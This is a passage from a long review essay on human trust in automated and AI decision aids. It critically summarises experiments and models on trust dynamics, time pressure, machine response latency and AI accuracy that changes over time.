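Researchers often describe trust as quick to lose and slow to gain. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured both the losses and the gains. They asked 75 people to recognise pictures with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and to rate their trust in it from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. On average, wrong recommendations lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points and right ones raised it by 1.2 to 1.9, depending on whether the participants' own answers had been correct.

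Trust clearly falls by more points after an error than it rises after a success, but this doesn't show that people give errors extra weight. A simple discounted estimate behaves the same way, because an estimate of 72% has 72 points to fall and only 28 to rise. If it moves 5.8% of the available distance each time, it falls by 4.2 points after an error and rises by 1.6 after a success. These match the average changes in trust among participants whose own answers were wrong both before and after the recommendation. Average trust in the three groups ranged from 57 to 82 at the end of the experiment, so a level of about 72 is realistic. A better test would look at people whose trust is near the middle of the scale, where a single discount rate moves the estimate equally far in both directions.

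Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, modeled trust with one linear equation for when a machine performs well and another for when it performs badly, because a single linear equation can't capture a person whose trust responds more strongly to one than to the other. They fitted the model to data from 51 people supervising simulated robots that searched for survivors, and suggested that a version for groups of similar people could track a supervisor's trust with few questionnaires.

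If people do give errors extra weight, their trust won't settle at the machine's accuracy. It settles where the expected rises and falls balance. For accuracy *p* and errors that count *w* times as much as successes, that level is

$$\frac{p}{p + w(1-p)}$$

With *w* = 3, trust in a machine that is right 95% of the time settles at about 86%. If accuracy falls to 80%, trust settles at 57%. Such a person overreacts to the drop, and their trust ends up further below the machine's true accuracy than it was before.

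Yang and colleagues also found that trust depends on more than the aid's accuracy. When participants first chose the right picture and the aid contradicted them, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they changed their answer and got it wrong, but by 3.7 if they kept it. An operator who catches a machine's errors may therefore trust it more than a colleague who uses the same machine and misses them.

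### Hidden states and memories

*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) replaced the running estimate with a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always in a state of low, medium or high trust that researchers can't observe directly. Each outcome changes the chances of moving to another state, and the current state affects the chance that the person accepts the next recommendation. Someone in the high state may therefore stay there through several errors and then suddenly drop to a lower one.

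Li and colleagues tested the hidden-state model on 245 online workers, who each made 20 judgements about people's incomes with an AI that was right in 15 of them. The model predicted whether a worker would accept the AI's recommendation better than a model in which people discount the AI's past accuracy and weigh costs against benefits. The hidden-state model had the advantage of using the workers' backgrounds and the details of each case, but it also beat general-purpose prediction methods that had this information. When the stakes were higher, people were 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points more likely to stay in the same trust state. This hints that trust may follow a changing machine more slowly when the stakes are high, but the AI's accuracy was the same for everyone and didn't drop partway through the experiment. The workers also learned each outcome immediately, and Li and colleagues caution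 that the model may not hold where people don't.

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) gives another account of why old experience lingers, using a general computer model of human memory in which recent and frequent experiences are the easiest to recall. In the simplest case, the strength of a memory falls with the square root of its age, so a memory 100 times as old is still a tenth as strong. If each new outcome instead discounts older ones by 5%, an outcome from 100 outcomes ago keeps less than 1% of its original weight.

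The task was to find a target in aerial images with help from either an automated assistant, which answered immediately and was right 70% of the time, or a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. The model overestimated the assistant's reliability at 77% to 81%, close to the 74% to 82% that people had estimated in an earlier experiment with 16 participants.

Lebiere and colleagues then simulated extra failures that lowered the assistant's overall reliability from 70% to about 63%. The version of the model given only the age of the assistant's data had originally chosen the commander 28% of the time. This rose to 40% when the failures came at random and to 49% when the same number came in the first third of the trials. Failures in the middle third had about the same effect as random ones. Early failures can have a lasting effect because someone who gives up on a machine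 early stops collecting experiences that could restore trust in it. If the model had only discounted old outcomes, the effect of the early failures would have mostly faded by the end.

Experiments still have to test this prediction, and the results support it more clearly for reliance than for belief. According to the article's text, the model's reliability estimates fell significantly after the early failures, but its table shows them level or slightly higher. The simulations also suggest that trust depends on the alternatives. When the commander failed early on, the model chose the assistant more often, even though the assistant had not improved.

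### What 24,000 simulated drivers can show

In *When to Trust the Machine*, Hani, Margondai and colleagues (2026) simulated 24,000 drivers, who each made 1,000 decisions with an automated assistant that was right 60%, 70% or 90% of the time. Some drivers got no explanations, and others got some combination of the assistant's confidence, reasons and uncertainty. The average gap between trust and accuracy was 0.454 without explanations and 0.261 with the fullest ones. The researchers concluded that transparency is vital for calibrated trust.

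No people took part in the simulation, so the results can only follow from the rules in the program. The researchers set trust to fall at an average rate of 0.30 after errors and to rise at 0.10 after successes. They then listed the faster fall among the patterns the simulation had confirmed, though they had put it in themselves. The benefit of explanations must also come from the program, because an explanation can affect a simulated driver only through a rule that someone has written.

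A simulation can show what a set of assumptions implies, which is useful when the implications aren't obvious. If trust moves by the stated fractions of the remaining distance, the balance formula gives long-run trust of 75%, 44% and 33% for the three assistants. So if errors count three times as much as successes, we should expect lasting distrust unless something else corrects it. Running the simulation 24,000 times makes these results more precise but adds no evidence that the assumptions are true of people.

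One assumption in the simulation looks doubtful. Without explanations, the simulated drivers' trust hardly changed in 1,000 decisions. People in the experiment by Yang and colleagues also saw no explanations and were shown only whether their final answers were right, but after 40 trials they trusted the more accurate aids more.

Some of the reported results also conflict. Without explanations, the drivers followed 17.6% of recommendations. On average 73% of recommendations were correct, so the drivers must have rejected at least 557 correct ones in every 1,000 recommendations. The paper defines such rejections as undertrust errors but reports only 16.3 per 1,000. Each assistant's accuracy stayed constant, so the simulation did not test how trust would follow a drop in accuracy.

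### Is calibration the right goal?

All these models compare trust with a true accuracy. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many decisions have no such number. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool's measurement of distance, but we can learn little from this about whether taking the path was a good decision.

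In their view, calibration presupposes that someone can say which recommendations were right. It needs a stable reference point, which may be missing if the AI changes what its user wants, and a decision problem whose goals, options and possible consequences are settled in advance. Decision theorists call such problems small worlds. In a large world, people don't know all the possible states and consequences, and may still be working out what they want. The hiker could have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced, but a tool that only compares two paths leaves those options out.

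The best available reply uses decision-theoretic measures of reliance, which don't require anyone to know the right answer when the choice is made. Guo and colleagues use a scoring rule that gives each choice a payoff once the facts are in. Their baseline is the score of the better of two fixed policies, always following the machine or always following the person's own first answer. Their benchmark is the score of an ideal chooser who uses all the available information to pick between the two answers in each case. The difference between the two scores is the most that case-by-case judgement could add.

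In the earlier example, Person A's first answers were right in 71 of 100 cases and the machine's in 80, so the baseline is 80. They disagreed in 31 cases, and the machine was right in 20 of those. An ideal chooser who could always tell which answer was better would get 91 right, 11 above the baseline, while A got 84. A followed the machine in 19 of the 31 disagreements. An ideal chooser who could follow it only 19 times would still get 90 right. A therefore lost one right answer, or 9% of the possible gain, by following the machine slightly too rarely, and six, or 55%, by following it in the wrong cases.

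Guo and colleagues call the first of these reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. They applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal chooser could gain little by consulting both.

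This partly answers the objection. Payoffs can count the hiker's injury as well as the distance, and probabilities can stand in for facts that nobody knows yet. But somebody still has to choose the payoffs and list the options. Benk and Sokol reply that the framework works only when the decision problem is already settled. They are right about this, and Guo and colleagues also limit the decision to two answers, the person's and the machine's. Their measure, like others that need a first answer from the person, is hard to use when there are only seconds to decide.

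However, a drop in accuracy doesn't remove the stable reference point. When a ship-recognition system's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the right answer for a cargo ship is still "cargo ship". Researchers would need to recalculate the baseline and the benchmark after the drop, but they could use the same scoring rule.

Fast systems meet the assumptions best when they identify something that people can verify later, such as a ship, a target in an image or a stuck valve, and somebody records the outcomes. A navigation system that recommends an exit meets them partly, because the destination is fixed and the journey time is measurable, but the driver never learns how long the other route would have taken. A recommendation to shut down a plant may rest on a fact that engineers can check, such as a leak, but may also involve a choice between safety and lost production that no measure of accuracy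 can settle.

A large-world problem remains one under a five-second deadline. The person at the controls has no time to reconsider the goals or look for other options, so they must rely on the choices the system's designer has already made. Calibrated trust can help a driver decide whether the recommended exit is quicker, but it doesn't help a driver who would have preferred a slower, safer road when the system compared only journey times.

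## Experiments on time pressure

In the model of checking, a shortage of time can lead one operator to accept every recommendation and another to reject every one. Experiments can measure which happens with particular people, tasks and machines. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) found the clearest rise in over-reliance, using a game in which online participants played doctors treating sick aliens.

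Each alien had its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, so a player with about a minute could work out the best medicine from what was on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of the aliens, a second-best one for 20% and a wrong one for 20%, and named a symptom in support. The best medicine scored 1 and the second-best 0.5, so the AI alone averaged 0.70. Swaroop and colleagues counted accepting either a second-best or a wrong recommendation as over-reliance, which is a wider definition than the one used so far.

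In the first experiment, 159 people played four five-minute rounds, two with a timer and two without. The timer counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. At zero it turned red and kept counting into negative numbers, but players could still answer. Those who saw the recommendation before deciding accepted 51% of the flawed recommendations without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). After playing with the timer, people tended to keep working quickly without it, which made the untimed rounds a poor comparison.

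The second experiment avoided this problem. Each of its 316 participants played a single 20-minute round, either timed or untimed throughout.

| Help from the AI | Score, untimed → timed | Seconds per alien, untimed → timed | Over-reliance, untimed → timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Recommendation before deciding | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Recommendation after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
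| Random mix of the three | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

The rise from 41% to 59% is statistically significant (p = 0.008). These players' average score per alien fell by only 0.03, and they treated an alien in 41 seconds instead of 76. At that pace, they treated about 29 aliens in 20 minutes instead of 16 and scored roughly 22 points instead of 12. They also accepted about seven flawed recommendations per round instead of fewer than three. Bad prescriptions do no harm in a game, but whether the faster pace would be worthwhile elsewhere depends on how much harm they do.

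Players who over-relied most on the AI in the first ten minutes usually did so in the last ten, with or without a timer. Swaroop and colleagues split the players into two halves by how much they over-relied in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten. With the timer running, only the less reliant half outscored both the AI alone and players without AI. Time pressure can therefore affect individuals quite differently, which an average effect does not show.

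### Pathologists with ten seconds

No one is an expert in alien medicine, so the game can't show what professionals would do. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Pathologists normally do this by eye because counting takes too long, and the estimate matters because genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells to work.

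The participants judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working cell-detection model that was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Participants gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it (p = 0.017). But they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one equally often in each condition, in 19 of 280 cases. A right answer here is one on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one type of DNA test. The 280 cases include all those in which the AI was right, so the 7% rate can't be compared with an over-reliance rate.

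Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made these mistakes worse, though no more frequent. In the 19 cases with a countdown, the final estimate was off by 27.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.4 in the 19 cases without one. The errors varied widely, with standard deviations of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

The rise in the weight of advice may also be partly an artefact, because the researchers used a version of the measure that ignores whether people move towards the advice or away from it. Suppose a pathologist estimates 40% in the first round and 30% in the second, while the AI says 60%. The pathologist has moved away from the AI, but the measure gives the advice a weight of 0.25. If people are less consistent when they have ten seconds, their weight of advice will rise even if they pay no more attention to the AI. In a second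 analysis, which does account for direction, the influence of the AI's estimate also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48, while that of the participant's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Less consistent first estimates could contribute to that shift too.

If the pathologists did rely on the AI more, they had some reason to. Working alone, they were off by 13.6 points on average without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, the figures were 11.7 and 12.2.

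### Faces and luggage

In the next group of experiments, a machine's advice helped people, but often less than it could have. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs were of the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants answered, saw a simulated facial-recognition system's answer, and could then change their own with no time limit. They knew the system was right in 92.3% of cases.

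Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after seeing the faces for two seconds and in 14.8% after ten seconds. Hua and colleagues read this as greater reliance under time pressure, but they also suggest a simpler explanation, that participants with less time had more answers to change. Their first answers were right about 63% of the time, compared with 68% after ten seconds, so they disagreed with the system more often.

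The researchers expected people to accept more of the system's errors after a shorter look, but found no significant increase. Each participant saw only two errors at each time limit, too few to rule out an increase. Wrong advice cut the share of right answers by 44% after a two-second look and by 31% after a ten-second look. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, produced no significant results.

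Time pressure made less difference than a general reluctance to follow the system. Participants' final answers were right 78% to 80% of the time, whatever the time limit. Always copying the system would have given 92.3%. The published counts imply that participants gave up a wrong first answer only about half the time when the system contradicted it.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen an X-ray image of a bag. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of high or low reliability. In one experiment the aid gave its advice before the inspection, and the shorter limit harmed performance as much with the aid as without it. In the other the advice came afterwards, and the shorter limit harmed only the people working alone. In both experiments, people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid by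 itself.

In two later experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2022), Rieger and Manzey had participants search for letters hidden in a simulated medical image by moving the mouse to uncover it piece by piece. Participants uncovered less of the image under time pressure, and also when they had a highly reliable aid, which suggests that they followed the aid without checking thoroughly. Even so, they were always worse than the aid alone at telling images with a target from images without one, so they must sometimes have overruled it when it was right.

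In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to uncover an X-ray image of a bag and look for a gun or a knife. They tested the novices with and without an aid that was right for 85% of the bags. Accuracy fell from 90.4% with ten seconds to 83.7% with five, and the drop was about the same with the aid as without it. The researchers found no sign that people depended on the aid more when they had less time. The novices were also less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

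### Less time, less acceptance

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people who had longer to make a final decision were more likely to follow an AI's suggestion. If time pressure simply made people rely on machines, more time should have had the opposite effect. Participants did spatial-reasoning and counting tasks. They gave a first answer alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer, and the researchers limited the time before and after the suggestion separately. The effect of having longer for the first answer depended on the task.

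An older military experiment measured how often people call on a machine when they are busy. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, asked participants to plan missile strikes by matching missiles to missions, and expected them to use the automation more as the workload grew. In an earlier account of this work, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues reported that calls to the automation rose significantly when the timing requirements changed towards the end of the session, but that planners did not clearly change their strategies. Asking a machine for more solutions is a form of reliance, but we can learn little from it about whether people accepted bad ones. Practice or tiredness may also have affected the results, since the pressure came late in the session.

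*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared time pressure with financial pressure, testing each separately on the same people. 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right half the time. Each right answer normally earned 50 cents. Under financial pressure, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. Under time pressure, a right answer earned the 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds. One group saw the AI's advice alone, another saw it with the influential words highlighted, and a third with an explanation written by ChatGPT.

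In the group with written explanations, the deadline made people less likely to switch from a wrong answer to correct advice and less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong (p < 0.01 for both). Both rates also fell in the group with highlighted words, but less clearly. Statistical models covering all three groups linked time pressure to people abandoning correct answers more often, but showed no clear effect on how often they switched to correct advice.

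Haduong and Smith conclude that rushed participants relied heavily on the AI, and one participant reported simply going along with it in the timed cases. But heavier reliance alone would have made people switch to right advice more often, and the written-explanation group did so less often. It seems more likely that people in that group became worse at telling right advice from wrong. Many hurried more than they needed to, taking about 20 seconds per review when they had 30. Under financial pressure, people spent 40% longer on their first answer, but their accuracy hardly changed.

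### Why the results disagree

*Offloading Score* (2026) cites what it calls robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools, and uses that claim to validate a new measure of reliance on AI tools. Participants had one hour or four hours to build a web application, and the measure passes if it gives the one-hour group a higher score. The experiment can't serve as evidence for the claim, because it assumes the claim is true. The studies the paper cites in support include those by Swaroop and colleagues, Hua and colleagues, and Haduong and Smith, whose results are more mixed than "robust" suggests.

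| Study | When people saw the advice | What the time limit shortened | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Before or after a first answer | The whole decision | More flawed advice accepted, clearly so only when it came first |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Along with the image | The whole decision | More weight on advice, no more right answers overturned |
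| Rieger and colleagues | Before inspecting the bag | The whole decision | No sign of more dependence |
| Hua and colleagues | After a first answer | Only the first look | More answers changed, no clear rise in errors accepted |
| Cao and colleagues | After a first answer | The first look or the final decision | Less acceptance when the final decision was short |
| Haduong and Smith | After a first answer | The whole decision | More right answers abandoned, and in one group less right advice taken |

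One possible cause is whether people see the advice before or after forming their own view. *Anchoring* is the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust too little away from it. People therefore stay close to whichever came first, the machine's recommendation or their own answer, and someone short of time may stop adjusting even sooner. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) uses this idea to reconcile the findings of Cao and colleagues with a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people saw an AI's recommendation at the start and departed from it less when they had less time.

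The alien game is the most direct test because it includes both orders. The timer raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points when the recommendation came first and by 8 when it came after a first answer. The 10-point difference fits the theory, but its standard error, calculated from the published standard errors, is about 8.5. The experiment therefore shows that a timer increases over-reliance when the recommendation comes first, but not that the increase is smaller in the other order. The 2021 luggage study fits the theory poorly, since the advice came first and people depended on it no more when they had less time.

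Anchoring on a first answer can't explain the face-matching results either. Those participants answered before they saw the advice, and they changed their answers more often after a shorter look. The results probably differ from those of Cao and colleagues because the researchers shortened different phases. People who see two faces only briefly form a weak first answer, then have unlimited time to reconsider it. Shortening the final phase gives people less time to be persuaded without weakening their first answer.

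Confidence data from the face-matching experiment support this account. In disagreements with the system, people gave up their first answer roughly 70% of the time when they had described it as a guess, but only about a quarter of the time when they had said they were definitely right. So time pressure can raise acceptance by weakening a person's own answer, or lower it by preventing them from reconsidering that answer.

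*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who took longer over a decision rejected more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. But the participants chose how long to take, and someone who already doubts a recommendation is likely to spend longer on it. The doubt may therefore have caused the delay, in which case the result may not contradict Cao and colleagues.

The difficulty of checking also matters. Players could solve the alien puzzles, but only slowly, so a timer took away a check that would have worked. Swaroop and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the puzzles. Among the more reliant players in the timed group that got a mix of help, accuracy on hard puzzles was 55% when the recommendation came first and 70% when it came after the player's first answer. On easy puzzles the order made little difference. This analysis was exploratory and covered only part of one group, but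 the result is what we'd expect if time pressure does most harm where a check is possible but slow.

By contrast, people judging hotel reviews are right only about 55% of the time, close to chance, and taking extra time under financial pressure barely helped them. Without a deadline, the written explanations helped people both accept right advice and resist wrong advice, but the deadline removed this benefit. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether a more transparent aid can offset the effects of a deadline.

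Under a deadline, an "all clear" is also harder to check than an alarm. A luggage screener who finds a knife can stop looking, but one who wants to confirm that a bag is safe has to search all of it. In the 2021 experiment by Rieger and colleagues, a five-second limit lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points for bags that held a weapon and by 4.0 for bags that didn't. Participants had to stop before they had searched far enough, and missing responses were scored as "no weapon".

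The remaining candidate is the machine's accuracy compared with the person's. A deadline usually makes people less accurate but doesn't affect the machine's accuracy, so the machine becomes more useful. Players of the alien game working alone scored 0.66 without a timer and 0.51 with one, while the AI scored 0.70, so it made sense for them to accept more recommendations with the timer. Novices looking for weapons had much less to gain from their aid, which was 85% accurate, because they were almost as accurate themselves even with five seconds.

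Time pressure can help people use a reliable aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* reports that in a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller, people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and performed worse than it did. Under time pressure they followed it and performed as well as the aid or better. Relative accuracy can't fully explain whether people follow advice, however, because the facial-recognition system was far more accurate than the participants at every time limit and they still rejected much of its correct advice.

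Over-reliance on an accurate machine is also hard to measure. If a system is right 92.3% of the time, participants see one error in every 13 cases, so an experiment of ordinary length gives them very few chances to accept a wrong recommendation. Haduong and Smith produced many errors by using an AI that was wrong half the time, but few people would keep using such a machine at work. The experiments with the best data on wrong recommendations therefore tend to use unrealistic machines.

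The time limits were artificial too. Rosbach and colleagues note that pressure on pathologists usually comes from the number of cases waiting rather than a countdown. A pathologist with a queue can spend longer on a suspicious image and hurry through the next ones, but a ten-second limit on each image doesn't allow this.

### Does the machine's own speed change trust?

The experiments so far limited people's time. People may also treat the time a machine takes to answer as a clue to how good the answer is. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants in total. Participants judged an algorithm's predictions as less accurate when they came slowly, and were less willing to rely on them, but they judged human forecasters' slower predictions as more accurate.

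The researchers attribute the difference to how people interpret effort. People take a long pause as a sign of effort from either a person or an algorithm. Because they consider prediction hard for humans, they think the effort improves a person's prediction. They don't think it improves an algorithm's, since they consider prediction easy for an algorithm and see no reason for it to need the extra time.

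Those studies concerned algorithms that make predictions. Chatbots also write and give advice, and a pause may seem more natural for those tasks. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes one view in which speed suggests fluency and competence, and another in which a longer wait suggests deliberation and care.

Newer evidence partly supports each view. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants received answers from the same language model after delays of different lengths. Modest pauses could make the answers seem better. A 20-second wait did not make them seem more thoughtful, and some participants became frustrated or wondered whether something had broken, especially when they had asked for advice. But trust ratings stayed high at every delay, which suggests that the wait affected people's impression of an answer more than their general trust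 in the system.

Tan, one of the researchers Washington Square News (2026) interviewed about the delay study, pointed out that a designer could make a model seem more powerful than it is by slowing it down. A user who takes the pause as a sign of careful work would then check the answer less, although it is no more likely to be right. In a real system, difficult cases might take longer to compute, but then a long pause could be a reason to check more.

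Yin, another of the researchers, told the newspaper that participants were not under time pressure. The study therefore did not test how a machine's delay reduces the time left to check its recommendation, which may be the most important effect of its speed in an emergency. If an operator must act within ten seconds and the recommendation takes six to appear, only four remain for checking it, even if the pause makes the machine seem thoughtful. A machine that answers in one second leaves nine, but it may seem so competent that the operator does not use them to check. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to vary the delay and the time left afterwards independently, and count how many right and wrong recommendations people accept.

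## Experiments on machines whose accuracy changes

To follow a change in a machine's accuracy, a person needs some sign of which recommendations were right, and outcome feedback is the most direct one. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether such feedback lets people correct for an AI whose stated confidence is inaccurate.

Two hundred people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score from 0 to 100%. They said whether they thought the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so watching closely didn't help. The only useful clue was the confidence score, which a perfect learner could have used to judge 97% of the answers correctly.

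The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment. In the standard version, it was usually right when its stated confidence was above 50% and usually wrong when it was below. The dividing line was 75% for an overconfident AI and 25% for an underconfident one. In the last version, the scores were inverted, so the AI was usually right when its stated confidence was low.

| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
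|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Inverted | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, participants took 62% of its wrong answers for right ones in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. Li and Steyvers described this learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence *c* into the chance *v* that the person gives it of being right:

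$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is how much the person relies on the AI's confidence score. After each outcome, both change in proportion to how surprising it was, much like the delta rule. The average participant began with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, and so gave the AI an even chance when it stated about 30% confidence. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, *b* had fallen to −1.9 and *w* had risen to about 2.8. The average participant then gave the AI an even chance at about 66% stated confidence, most of the way to the correct 75%.

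With the overconfident AI, the fitted learning rate for baseline trust was higher after errors (0.46) than after successes (0.29), but with the underconfident AI it was higher after successes (0.51) than after errors (0.14). People seem to have given more weight to whichever outcome was more informative, which is hard to explain if errors carry a fixed extra penalty.

Inverted scores were much harder to learn. In the group that saw them, 44% of people were right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. On average, these people ended up ignoring the scores (*w* = 0.01). They had stopped believing that high confidence meant a right answer, but they hadn't learned to read the scale backwards.

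None of these AIs changed during the session, so participants had to revise an expectation they had brought with them. An expectation learned from the machine itself might be easier or harder to revise.

### When nobody says who was right

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared students who got feedback with students who didn't. The students answered 30 questions about science, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an assistant and could change their answers. The researchers instructed the assistant, the language model GPT-4.5, to argue as persuasively as possible for whichever answer they assigned it.

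The largest experiment reported in detail had 420 students. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued for a wrong answer with every student, on a question that the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. Only some students found out the correct answer after each conversation. For comparison, other groups got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The table shows the share of students who adopted the wrong answer in the end.

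| Advice and feedback | First four answers right | First four answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, the assistant's record changed how often students followed it in the conversations by 46 percentage points (p < 0.001). Without feedback, students followed the assistant that had always been wrong slightly more often than the one that had always been right, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.35).

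The first column also shows a drawback of feedback. Some students had an assistant that was right four times and then suddenly failed in the fifth conversation. Of these, 67% of those who had received feedback were misled by the failure, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. With roughly 50 students in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Students who received feedback had learned that the assistant had a good record, which made them more likely to trust it when it failed.

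Two smaller experiments used a final question that students were unsure about. With feedback, 95% of students agreed with an assistant that had been right four times, and 61% agreed with one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. The students were so unsure that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the 61% overstates how many still trusted the assistant after four errors in a row.

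Students without feedback had some sense of how often the assistant was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often it had been wrong at an average of 4.0 when it was always wrong and 3.0 when it was always right. They could also resist some false arguments. In their first conversation, about a question they felt sure of, the assistant persuaded 88% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 54% when it argued for a falsehood. But doubting a particular argument doesn't seem to have made them warier of the assistant later.

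Participants adjusted quickly when they got feedback. In the first experiment, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 56% of students in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. But it takes only a few outcomes to detect that a machine is always wrong, and dozens to detect a drop in accuracy from 95% to 80%.

### Advice that gets worse and recovers

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four experiments, with 131 participants in total, in which the accuracy of advice declined more gradually. Participants sorted images into two categories, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice from a simulated AI. Some judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and others sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first three blocks of 24 images. Its expected accuracy then fell to 75%, 60%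 and 45% in the next three blocks and returned to 90% for the last three. Nobody told participants of the changes, and the article mentions feedback on their answers only for practice trials.

The researchers measured performance as *d′*, which is zero for someone who can't tell the categories apart and rises as they get better at it. With advice, *d′* was about 2.0 before the decline, between 1.3 and 1.4 during it, and 2.0 again afterwards. Even during the decline, it was above the 0.95 participants had reached without advice, although practice may have helped in the second session. Over the whole session, participants accepted 45% of the wrong advice and rejected 14% of the right advice.

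Peters and Scharlau had expected people to catch more errors after the bad spell, since they had just seen so many. Performance was no better or worse than before it, which suggests that participants had not given up on the AI. Half of the participants had been told at the outset to stay sceptical. They gained slightly less from correct advice than the others and were not clearly better at resisting wrong advice.

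The article gives conflicting accounts of whether participants' trust rose or fell after the advice got worse. According to the abstract, reported trust rose and distrust fell, but the results, discussion and conclusion report the opposite. The published regression doesn't resolve the conflict, because under the article's listed coding, the positive coefficient for trust (0.17) would ordinarily mean a rise, but the text describes it as a fall. If trust rose, participants may not have noticed that the advice had got worse, but if it fell, they noticed without feedback and then used the recovered advice much as they had before.

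The ratings did not change substantially after the machine's accuracy first dropped, from 90% to 75%. This isn't surprising, since the block had only 24 images, and even someone who knew every outcome would need to see about 50 to have strong evidence of a drop that size.

The last three blocks are also a small test of improving automation. Performance recovered as soon as the advice did, but the ratings of trust and distrust stayed close to their levels at the end of the decline. Both measures were needed to detect the recovery in performance and any lasting change in attitude.

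*Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) summarises two earlier studies of systems that improve or decline, one by Tolmeijer and colleagues and one by Nourani and colleagues. Both concluded that a good first impression is important for trust to develop. In the study by Nourani and colleagues, people who knew enough about the subject could adjust their trust as they watched the system's performance change.

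### One error, early or late

If first impressions matter most, an error at the start should reduce trust more than the same error at the end. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested this in September 2024 with 364 people recruited online. Each participant played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social-media moderator looking for content harmful to children, and saw an AI classify 14 images. The AI either made no errors or wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. The mistake was serious for some participants and minor for others. After the last image, all participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

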